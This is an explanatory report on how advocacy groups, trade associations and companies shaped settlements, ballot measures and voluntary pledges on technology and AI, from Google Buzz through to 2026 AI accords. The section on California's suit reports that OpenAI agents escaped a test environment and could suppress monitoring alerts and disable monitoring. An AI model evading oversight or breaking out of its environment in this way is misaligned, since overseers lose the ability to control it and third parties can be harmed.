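On 9 February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside its email service, Gmail. Buzz built each user's network from the people they emailed and chatted with most, and other people could see these lists of contacts. The lists could reveal someone's doctor, lawyer or lover, according to EPIC's *In re Google Buzz*. Gmail users saw a screen with two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox", and clicking either one turned Buzz on.

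EPIC complained to the FTC on 16 February. It wanted Google to make Buzz opt-in, ask for consent before changing its privacy policy, stop building networks from private address books, and let users accept or reject followers from the outset. Within weeks EPIC filed its *Supplemental Materials in Support of Pending Complaint and Request for Injunction*, arguing that Buzz also broke Gmail's privacy notice, in which Google had promised to use contact lists only "in order to provide the service to you".

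The FTC announced a settlement on 30 March 2011. Its allegations and terms, as described in the FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011), compare with EPIC's filings as follows:

| EPIC, early 2010 | FTC, March 2011 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Allegations** | | |
| Clicking "Nah, go to my inbox" still activated Buzz | Google deceived users about their ability to decline certain features | Close |
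| Buzz used contact lists for a purpose that Gmail's notice ruled out | Google falsely told people signing up for Gmail that it would use their information only for email | Close |
| Google never obtained "explicit consent" | Google broke a promise to ask before using information for a new purpose | Close |
| Not in EPIC's summary of its complaint | Google misrepresented its compliance with a US–EU data transfer scheme | None |
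| **Terms** | | |
| Make Buzz opt-in, and ask for consent before policy changes | Express consent before new sharing with third parties that goes against earlier promises, in all Google products | Partial |
| Stop using private contacts to build networks | No such term | None |
| Let users accept or reject followers | No such term | None |
| No request | A comprehensive privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years | None |

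EPIC's filings resemble the FTC's allegations more than the settlement's terms. Even the similar allegations are weaker evidence of EPIC's influence than they seem, because everyone was describing the same product. Anybody writing about the welcome screen would quote the "Nah" button, as the FTC did in its complaint. Google had received thousands of user complaints, and journalists were writing about the privacy flaw by 10 February, six days before EPIC filed. The argument about Gmail's privacy notice is less obvious, but an FTC lawyer who suspected deception would have read Google's policies anyway.

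Better evidence comes from the FTC's correspondence. According to EPIC (2010), the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection wrote that the group's complaint "raises interesting issues". The FTC also mentioned the complaint when it announced the settlement, although it didn't say that the complaint had prompted the investigation. On the four-step scale, the consent term falls between a documented request followed by a change (step 2) and matching text without a record (step 3). EPIC made a dated request, and the FTC received it, but no drafts of the order are public, so outsiders can't tell when or why the term was added.

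Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch voted for the settlement but had "substantial reservations" about the consent term. He wrote that Google had promised to ask for consent but had never said that users would have to opt in, so the requirement was "seemingly brand new". That rules out Google's own policy as the source of the opt-in wording and makes it somewhat likelier that the wording came from EPIC's request. However, Rosch had already questioned opt-in rules in response to a preliminary privacy report by FTC staff, so the idea was also circulating inside the agency.

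Rosch then asked why Google would accept a 20-year term that seemed to go against its own interests. Besides avoiding the cost of litigation, he suggested, Google might have wanted to get the FTC "off its back" while other agencies were challenging it, or hoped that the FTC would use the term as leverage against its competitors. He offered no evidence for either explanation, but a term that looks like a victory for campaigners may also benefit the company that signs it.

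The privacy programme, which the FTC had never required of a company before, was probably the FTC's own idea. *Google Settles FTC Deceptive Privacy Practice Charges Regarding Google Buzz*, by the law firm Hunton, contrasts it with the comprehensive security programmes familiar from data security cases. Fencing in allows steps like extending a standard security term to privacy. EPIC didn't ask for the programme, but its complaint may have led to it indirectly by helping to start the case.

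Outsiders won no changes to the order after the FTC published the proposed version. In *Google Buzz Proposed Consent Order*, Givens, writing for the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, asked the commission to define "express affirmative consent", require it for more than third-party sharing, and spell out what the privacy programme must contain. In October 2011 the FTC told commenters that it would issue the order "without any modifications", according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011). Any influence EPIC had on the text therefore came before the FTC and Google agreed on it. EPIC later sued the agency to make it enforce the order (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief*).

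### Rytr

Outsiders also ask enforcers to drop settlement terms, and in Rytr's case the FTC eventually dropped the whole order. Rytr sold a package of more than 40 writing tools, including one that wrote customer reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this tool filled its reviews with details that users hadn't supplied. The agency argued that anyone who posted such a review would almost certainly be deceiving shoppers. Rytr agreed to a ban on offering any service that generates reviews.

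The FTC relied on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a firm that gives others the means to deceive the public is responsible for the deception. Courts had applied it to a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool, and to makers of punch boards for illegal lotteries. The dispute was over whether the doctrine also covers a tool with both honest and dishonest uses.

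Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the FTC's theory would apply equally to pencils and word processors. He pointed out that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr, and wrote that banning tools like Rytr's outright "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". He would have held a seller liable only if the product had no reasonable honest use, or if the seller knew or had reason to know that a customer would use it to deceive.

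During the comment period, trade associations and consumer groups took opposite sides:

- The Software & Information Industry Association asked the FTC to withdraw the order. In SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), dated 4 November, it objected to "a harmful extension of means and instrumentalities liability to providers of multi-use tools".
- TechNet, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called the FTC's action "overbroad", according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*.
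- Consumer Reports (2024) urged the FTC to approve the settlement, because fraudulent reviews would "poison the marketplace of information for consumers".
- The Consumer Federation of America (2024), EPIC and the National Consumers League supported the case and asked for stronger remedies. They wanted AI companies to have to restrict what their tools produce when a prompt is clearly intended to break the law.

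The FTC thanked a supporter, answered TechNet's objections and made the order final on 16 December 2024, with Ferguson and Holyoak again dissenting.

A year later Ferguson was chairman. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the commission cancelled the Rytr order by a vote of 2–0, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action to implement the plan.

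The trade associations meet step 2 on the evidence scale, because they asked the FTC on a known date to withdraw the order and it did so 13 months later. But the wording of the argument against the order passed from the officials to the lobbyists, though an investigator who found the same argument in both places might assume the reverse. Ferguson had published his objections almost six weeks before SIIA's letter, and in a post for SIIA, Lekas built his case against the order largely on quotations from Ferguson and Holyoak. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* quotes Ferguson's dissent three times, including the lines about pencils and the cradle, and doesn't mention either association.

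The letters probably made little difference to the outcome. Ferguson had voted against the order twice before he had the power to cancel it, and the presidential election changed the commission's majority. If the associations had an effect, it was more likely on the Action Plan's instruction to review old orders. To show this, an investigator would need a dated request for such a review that reached the White House before July 2025.

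Rytr had accepted the ban, so it was in no position to fight the theory behind it, but much larger companies had reason to. Lekas asked ChatGPT for five fictional reviews of a blue jeans seller and got them almost at once, with details he hadn't asked for. If Rytr was liable, he argued, it was hard to see why the makers of general chatbots would not be. TechNet's members had a stake in an order that didn't name any of them, and such a stake gives competitors a reason to intervene in each other's settlements. Holyoak had raised a related objection in an earlier case, that the FTC was asserting a novel legal theory only in consent orders, away from court scrutiny.

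### Meta

Meta's settlement of August 2026 covers far more ground than the Buzz or Rytr orders, and many more people have claimed a share in it. Even the number of attorneys general varies between accounts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives 51, while Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, give 52. The main conduct terms for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram are:

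- limits on night-time access and notifications, and on daily time
- an option to switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised
- hidden like and reaction counts by default
- a ban on certain "cosmetic procedure" filters
- more tools for parents, and prompts to take a break
- a system, within a year, for telling under-13s, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy

Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance described three of these, the chronological feed, the muted notifications and the hidden like counts, as "design protections young people have demanded for years". He gave no dates or documents, so his claim is at step 4, claim only. A letter or petition from before the settlement talks could raise it to step 3. Even then, the states might have thought of the same protections themselves, since any critic of Instagram would name these features.

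Other advocates who wanted a redesign mostly got settings that a teenager or parent can use. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, said the settlement relied too much on parental controls and did too little about default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Teenagers can switch to the chronological feed, but Meta doesn't have to make it the default. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that the deal leaves infinite scroll alone.

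They did better on independent auditing. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, welcomed this. But the auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, the groups that pushed for limits on Instagram will find it hard to tell whether the limits work.

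The trial better explains why Meta settled when it did. Four states had begun presenting their case in Oakland less than ten days earlier, and Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta, had testified the week before. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the evidence at trial and pending legislation in California. He didn't claim credit for his own group, though a campaigner also has reasons to praise legislation. Neither the trial nor the bills explain why the settlement has these particular terms.

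One clause makes part of Meta's payment depend on its rivals, which shows that competitors can affect a settlement without taking part in it. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap among these rivals, along with TikTok and YouTube. If the rivals accept similar rules, Meta must also extend its night-time block and tighten its daily time limit. In 2011 Rosch only suspected that Google hoped its own terms would bind its competitors, but Meta has a similar arrangement in writing.

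James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta is trying to push the whole industry towards strict age checks and controls, and might succeed. The clause would suit Meta, because teenagers who hit a time limit on Instagram could otherwise move to TikTok. It would also suit the states, which would get more money and wider protection. No public document shows which side proposed it.

Bansal and Hendrix describe no conduct term on AI chatbots. The daily limit might cover the time a teenager spends talking to a chatbot inside Instagram, depending on how the agreement defines use of the app, but it wouldn't control what the chatbot says. Campaigners have to look to the cases against AI companies for rules on that.

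### Cases that have not produced settlements

As of 17 November 2026, neither the state lawsuits against OpenAI nor the FTC's investigation of AI developers had led to settlement terms. Outside groups can therefore still influence the terms before anyone drafts them, as EPIC could in the months after Buzz launched. Any specific demands they publish now will also be evidence later of whether they influenced the terms.

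The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October allege that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports their claims that it has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or harm others. On 17 November Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, joined them with a $2 billion suit that accuses OpenAI of lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety (Konnath, 2026). OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. If the states settle, the allegations suggest that the terms would cover age limits, crisis responses and advertising claims, and the Meta deal could partly serve as a model.

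California's suit of 16 November concerns a separate matter, the July attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. Rob Bonta, who sued a year after signing the memorandum with OpenAI, calls the company a "public nuisance" and says its safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

According to the Associated Press, much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A company's own safety report can therefore serve the same purpose as an outside complaint. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab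 had identified, and that OpenAI had been transparent about the incident. Developers may take the suit as a reason to publish less, although a company that hid such findings would risk a stronger deception claim.

So far the EyesOnOpenAI coalition can't claim the lawsuit as a response to its May letter about the 2025 deal. The suit is about how OpenAI trains and tests its models, and the Associated Press doesn't mention the coalition's main requests.

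In October, 40 attorneys general also filed a notice in the bankruptcy case of Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They raised concerns about the company's safety practices and the private conversations it holds, including children's. A notice imposes no duties by itself, but the states may still influence how user data is handled, since the Alaska attorney general's office has said it helped secure privacy protections in the case.

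In the same week, Bonta reached a $6 million settlement with Chrome Holding, the genetic testing company formerly called 23andMe, that lets customers demand the deletion of their data whoever owns the company. A similar term would require any buyer of Character.AI to keep its voluntary limits for minors.

The FTC investigation could affect more companies than any of these cases. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was looking into the dangers of leading developers' technology and expected to demand information within weeks. An FTC official confirmed the investigation, which had begun before the Hugging Face incident.

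METR's inclusion is unusual because an evaluator would normally be a source of evidence about developers. Its correspondence with them might show which tests or safeguards it asked for and which they refused. Investigators of influence usually lack this evidence. But information requests can't obtain it, so the public would probably see it only if the case reached court or the FTC quoted it in a complaint.

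If the FTC's commissioners consistently apply their reasoning in the Rytr case, they won't penalise a developer merely because someone could misuse its model. They would need to show that the developer misled the public, or knew or should have known how a customer would use the product. Outsiders who want to influence an order would then do best to document the gap between a company's safety promises and its conduct, as EPIC did with Gmail's privacy notice.

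## What happens when a company bargains directly with an advocacy group?

An advocacy group that sues a company, or threatens it with a public vote, can become a party to the agreement instead of writing letters to the officials who negotiate it. Its influence is then easier to trace because its signature or endorsement is on record. But a joint text may not show who wanted which clause, and the group may concede something that matters more to other people than to itself.

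### The ACLU and Clearview AI

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the public internet, made a "faceprint" of each face (a numerical description that a computer can match), and sold police forces a search service that could identify a stranger from a picture. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get permission before they collect such data and lets individuals sue. On 28 May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois branch and four Illinois groups sued Clearview in Cook County. They sued on behalf of their members, clients and programme participants, according to the ACLU's page on the case.

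The ACLU's *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Order and Dismissal* describes their request as injunctive relief, meaning court orders about what a company may do. Clearview replied that it had already ended its business in Illinois, that BIPA didn't reach conduct elsewhere or apply to photographs, and that the First Amendment protected its work, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in a database of AI litigation. The two sides settled on 4 May 2022. A week later the judge signed what the parties called a consent order, though it came from a court, like a consent judgment, and not from an agency. The main terms were:

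- a permanent, nationwide ban on giving private companies or individuals access to the app, with exceptions for access that BIPA allows
- the same ban for government employees who act outside their official duties
- a five-year ban on access in Illinois, including for state and local police

According to the ACLU's *Proposed Consent Order*, Clearview admitted no fault. The judge didn't rule on either side's arguments, but under the signed settlement, which the ACLU published, the court kept the power to enforce the terms.

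The evidence that the ACLU and its partners influenced the limits as a whole reaches step 2 on the scale, a documented request followed by a matching change. No public draft shows who proposed any particular limit. There is some evidence of what Clearview would have done without the lawsuit. *What Can You Do With A Few Billion Faceprints?*, in Today's General Counsel, cites a *Washington Post* report on a presentation that Clearview gave to investors some months before the settlement, when it was considering more private sales in sectors such as financial services and real estate. The nationwide ban therefore closed off business that Clearview wanted. The Illinois ban probably changed less, since Clearview said it had already left the state, but it made that withdrawal enforceable until May 2027.

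Each side got something that a trial might have denied it. The ACLU won a ban that covers Texas, though a judge might have agreed with Clearview that an Illinois law couldn't govern its sales there. Clearview kept its sales to police outside Illinois. BIPA exempts contractors working for state or local government, and Clearview had filed a counterclaim under that exemption. Clearview called the settlement "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*, and the ACLU headed its press release *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*.

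The settlement did less for people whose main worry was the police. In Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business*, Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that didn't sign the deal, said that privacy laws must also ban government use of face recognition. He praised BIPA and blamed gaps in the law, not the ACLU. The settlement ended the plaintiffs' own claims, but other people could still bring theirs.

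The ACLU's influence on Clearview began long before the lawsuit. A lawyer for its Illinois branch, quoted in Engadget's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of facial recognition data*, said the branch had led the effort to pass BIPA fourteen years earlier. Without that law, which let private parties sue, the groups would have had to persuade a public official to bring the case.

### Two ballot measures become one

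In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a California bill that would have required companies to meet safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors. These chatbots can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, said in the group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* that Newsom had been under "tremendous pressure" from the industry. But Newsom signed a milder bill by Senator Steve Padilla, which requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI.

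Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act, which took much of its wording from the vetoed bill, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. On 5 December a lawyer acting for OpenAI filed a rival measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025), which largely restated the law Newsom had just signed and complained that "opponents of AI" were trying to block it. The filing named Common Sense's measure and provided that, if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect. Common Sense's measure also contained a clause to cancel its rivals, according to Ballotpedia (2025).

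Five weeks later the two sides merged their proposals in Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), filed on 8 January. The table compares the three texts. The column on Common Sense's original proposal is based on *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), a summary by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan advisers.

| Subject | OpenAI's original | Common Sense's original | Joint text |
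|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Companion chatbots, except some video game bots and voice assistants | Companion chatbots without those exceptions, and other AI products for children | Most consumer chatbots, except voice assistants and narrow tools |
| Harmful chatbots | Suicide protocol, reminders every three hours, measures against sexual images | Ban on offering minors chatbots capable of listed harms | Reasonable measures against listed harms |
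| Age checks | Duties only towards users known to be minors | None in the summary | Age estimation, with protective settings if the age is unclear |
| Sale of children's data | No new limit | Child's consent, or a parent's under 13 | A parent's consent for everyone under 18 |
| Independent audits | None | Yes, with summaries in a public database | Yes, with confidential full reports |
| State penalties | None specified | $25,000 per violation | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful |
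| Lawsuits by injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Triple damages or $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child), whichever is greater | None for breaches of the new duties |
| Schools | None | Ban on internet devices in class, AI literacy reviews | None |

Common Sense dropped its ban, most of the penalties and all its provisions on schools. It had argued that companion chatbots were too dangerous for minors, but now backed a measure that let minors use them. OpenAI abandoned its position that the existing law was enough and accepted audits, parental controls, a ban on advertising targeted at children and rules that covered general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also pledged at least $10 million to the campaign, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

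Some joint terms fall outside the range of the two originals. The joint text is stricter than either on data sales, requiring a parent's consent up to age 18. On lawsuits, it is weaker than both in one respect. Each original let harmed people sue over any breach of its requirements. The joint text keeps that right for the duties in the 2025 law but gives the attorney general sole power to enforce the new ones. It also bars the use of section 17200, California's general law against unfair business practices, for claims based on the new duties. Neither side had asked for these limits in its public filing. They suit a company that expects lawsuits, but outsiders can't tell who proposed them without drafts from the five weeks of talks.

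The authorship claims conflict as well. The joint announcement that Common Sense Media (2026) published on 9 January describes the measure as "authored by Common Sense Media". The official record shows an amendment to OpenAI's own initiative, filed by the same lawyer, Thomas Hiltachk, who called himself its proponent. The sponsors may have filed an amendment for convenience, because they had little time to qualify for the November ballot. Both accounts can be partly true. The audits come from Common Sense's side, which had proposed them before the merger. The clause that lets lawmakers amend the measure only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only to further its purposes, matches OpenAI's December filing word for word. OpenAI's drafting of that clause is therefore documented, which is the strongest step on the scale.

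### Why other groups objected

On 4 February, eight people from other organisations, including Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction, wrote to the chairs of four legislative committees, urging them to scrutinise the measure (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). They hoped this would lead to "more thorough proposals". The filed text supports some of their objections better than others.

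The most serious criticism concerned mental harm. The measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Companies would have had to assess and reduce only risks of that kind, so a chatbot that left a teenager deeply depressed but uninjured would have fallen outside the main duty. The critics went too far in suggesting that all the child protections depended on this definition, since a separate clause on emotional dependence and simulated romance did not.

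They also objected that the measure appeared to prevent class actions, in which many people sue together. The clause preserves the right of a child, or a parent acting for the child, to sue under other laws "in an individual capacity," but not as part of a class. It doesn't expressly forbid class actions, but a company's lawyers could argue that they were left out deliberately. This was a reasonable fear, since few families can afford to sue a large developer alone.

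Other points in the letter were weaker. It described OpenAI as a nonprofit that was probably exempt from the privacy rules, although a for-profit company has run its business since the 2025 restructuring. It claimed that a chatbot would have to be certain that a child "will" suffer harm before alerting a parent, when the text required only "a material risk". The critics were right that the full audit reports would be confidential, but they didn't mention that the attorney general would have to publish high-level summaries. The text doesn't specify whether these summaries would name the companies.

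The critics had their own interests in the outcome. The two organisations that circulated the letter had sponsored AI laws in the legislature, according to LAist, and a voter-approved measure would have made such laws harder to pass. Padilla called the merged measure a significant breakthrough but thought lawmakers should handle the issue, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). He believed the measure would amend the state constitution, but the filed text would have changed only an ordinary statute.

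OpenAI did not comment in time for LAist's story on the letter. The sponsors had explained the merger in January, when Steyer said that working together was better than confusing voters with competing measures. That reason does not explain why the merged measure limited lawsuits.

### What a threat is worth

A simple sum explains why each side might settle. Let *q* be the chance that the group wins its vote or lawsuit, *L* the company's loss if it does, and *C* the company's cost of fighting. Let *G* be the value of winning to the group and *K* its cost. The company does better with any deal that costs it less than

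qL + C

and the group does better with any deal worth more to it than

qG − K

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ballot measure has a 50 percent chance of passing, would cost a company $200 million if it passed, and would cost $30 million to fight. The company should accept any deal that costs it less than 0.5 × 200 + 30 = $130 million. If the advocacy group values a win at 100 points and avoiding the campaign at 10, it should accept any deal worth more than 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 points.

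Now the company files a rival measure that would cancel the group's measure if it got more votes, and the group's chance falls to 30 percent. The company's limit drops to $90 million and the group's minimum to 20 points. The rival measure has weakened the likely deal before anyone votes. OpenAI may have filed its December text partly for this reason, since most of that text already was, or soon would be, the law. Critics called the move manipulative. Common Sense's clause put similar pressure on OpenAI, because it could have cancelled a measure that OpenAI had paid to pass.

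A company and an advocacy group can reach a deal more easily when the terms burden the company little and matter a lot to the group. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, so a duty to offer parental controls was probably much less of a burden than a ban would have been. A fight would have been expensive for both sides. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful California ballot measure about the status of their workers. Common Sense also needed money to collect 546,651 valid signatures, and the merger turned an opponent with a large budget into its main funder.

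If the judge had accepted Clearview's First Amendment defence, the ruling could have weakened Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) for everyone in the state. But Clearview also knew that BIPA claims could be expensive. A lawyer quoted in the ACLU's press release came from a firm that had recently won a $650 million BIPA settlement from Facebook. The threat of a lawsuit also lasts until a court rules, whereas the threat of a ballot measure expires on a fixed date. California's deadline for verifying signatures was 25 June, after which Common Sense would have had to wait for a later election.

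### Who the groups spoke for

The Clearview plaintiffs sued on behalf of people they could identify, and they gave up only their own claims. Common Sense didn't claim to have a mandate from particular families, and no child or parent had appointed it to bargain, yet the measure it endorsed would have limited how every family in California could enforce the new rules. Voters would have decided whether to adopt the measure, which is more of a check than the public had on the Clearview deal. Critics had already argued that voters would need complete information, and an endorsement from a children's group would have been a powerful advertisement.

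A deal with one group can weaken the others, because the company gains a respected ally and opponents have to explain why they reject something that a children's charity supports. In this case, the lock on later amendments would have made the effect last. But a deal can also help the groups left out. Once the company has publicly accepted terms it used to resist, they can ask for more.

The measure's formal status is unclear. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* lists no step after February, when state officials cleared it for signature gathering. In March, EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to "fully withdraw" the measure, which suggests that OpenAI had stepped back from it without formally withdrawing it.

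Meanwhile, the legislature passed its own chatbot law, Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him to take his own life. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law requires crisis support, age verification, parental controls, limits on advertising to children and a way to report incidents. The joint ballot text has counterparts to all of these. The law also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health. The lack of such liability was the gap that the February critics had put first.

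Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the law, was among the four people the critics had written to. The critics' claim to have influenced the liability clause is still only at about step 3, matching text without a record. Bauer-Kahan had written the vetoed bill of 2025, so she may have wanted strong rules all along, and Common Sense's original measure had included damages for harmed children.

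OpenAI negotiated with the law's authors and then announced its support. Its spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic secured an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. OpenAI's January deal may have made it harder to oppose terms it had already accepted, but the Raine case and other families' lawsuits were also pressuring it not to oppose them.

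## Who wrote the safety pledges made to governments?

The public usually sees only the finished text of a voluntary pledge. AI developers have made three prominent pledges: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Reporters have named the person who circulated the draft only for the 2026 pledge, and he runs one of the companies that signed it.

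### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not invited, according to Fortune (2023). The administration's worries included job losses, new tricks for hackers, deepfakes and the dangers of self-driving vehicles. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, promised among other things to have insiders and outside experts test their models before release, protect the models from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images.

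The promises on hacking and deepfakes match the worries from May. The companies' only promise about jobs was to support training, and they promised nothing specific about self-driving vehicles. The match is weak evidence that the White House chose the subjects, because researchers and campaigners had been raising the same ones. The two sides published no drafts that would show who proposed a particular sentence.

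The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI safety, issued that October, covered some of them, but Donald Trump revoked it after he took office in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

At the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments by sixteen companies. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and the British government had described the practice in a paper the next month. It is not publicly known who turned this idea into the Seoul wording. Most of the signatories eventually published a framework.

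### What the 2026 accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes up one page. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). It describes four layers of control for each company, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

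1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

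The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord contained no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that it is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, came to the White House that day but did not sign.

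In some ways the accord commits its signatories to less than the earlier pledges did. All of them except Nvidia were among the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to hold back any model they couldn't make safe enough. The accord sets no thresholds and doesn't commit companies to hold back any model. The 2023 pledge included public reports on what models can and can't do, but under the accord the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

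The 2026 accord goes further on auditing than the earlier pledges. The 2023 pledge provided for outsiders to test models, and in Seoul the companies promised only to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in checking their frameworks. The accord calls for an outsider to check the controls themselves. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer with modest controls that worked as designed would pass.

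### Zuckerberg's reported draft

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), published the day after the signing, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The two had sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and discussed concerns over AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles that the big AI companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support.

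24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a later Vietnamese article that relays stories from Politico and Business Insider, dates the dinner to 24 September, five days before the signing. It adds that Zuckerberg, Johnson and Huang stayed in touch to finish the text and that Zuckerberg presented it at the White House lunch.

*Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) lists the sources for the story. Semafor's Gold had one source, and two more confirmed the account. Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Some people may have talked to both outlets, so the total could be anywhere from five to eight, all anonymous. Meta declined to comment to Politico, and Nvidia and the White House had not responded when 24h published its article. No named participant confirms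 or denies the account in any of these reports.

Zuckerberg came closest to claiming authorship when he told reporters that day that the accord was "a start" and something "that the whole industry could come to". Any signatory might well say that, whether or not they had helped write it.

The account is at step 4 of the evidence scale, claim only, because nobody has published the draft and no recipient has gone on record. It is strong for a step 4 account because two newsrooms reported it on the same day, and executives at several companies would have known if it were false. The sources' motives are harder to judge, since someone close to Meta might want to advertise Zuckerberg's influence, while someone at a rival might want to blame him for a weak text. An email with the draft attached would move the account to step 1, documented drafting.

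The reports are much less clear about who wrote the text. Two of Politico's five sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape it before the lunch. Without the circulated draft, outsiders can't tell whether the external auditor, for example, was in Zuckerberg's version or came from someone who wanted a stronger accord.

If the account is right, Zuckerberg wrote a first draft of promises that five other companies then made, so Meta was an outside party to each of their commitments. Lobbying reports and information requests would reveal little of this, because they miss most conversations between chief executives and the Speaker or the president's closest advisers.

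### What the signatories had wanted

In August, Zuckerberg had already been arguing with the White House about AI oversight. The administration was considering a national body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees. The new body would have tested advanced models for security risks before their release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and senior officials supported the idea.

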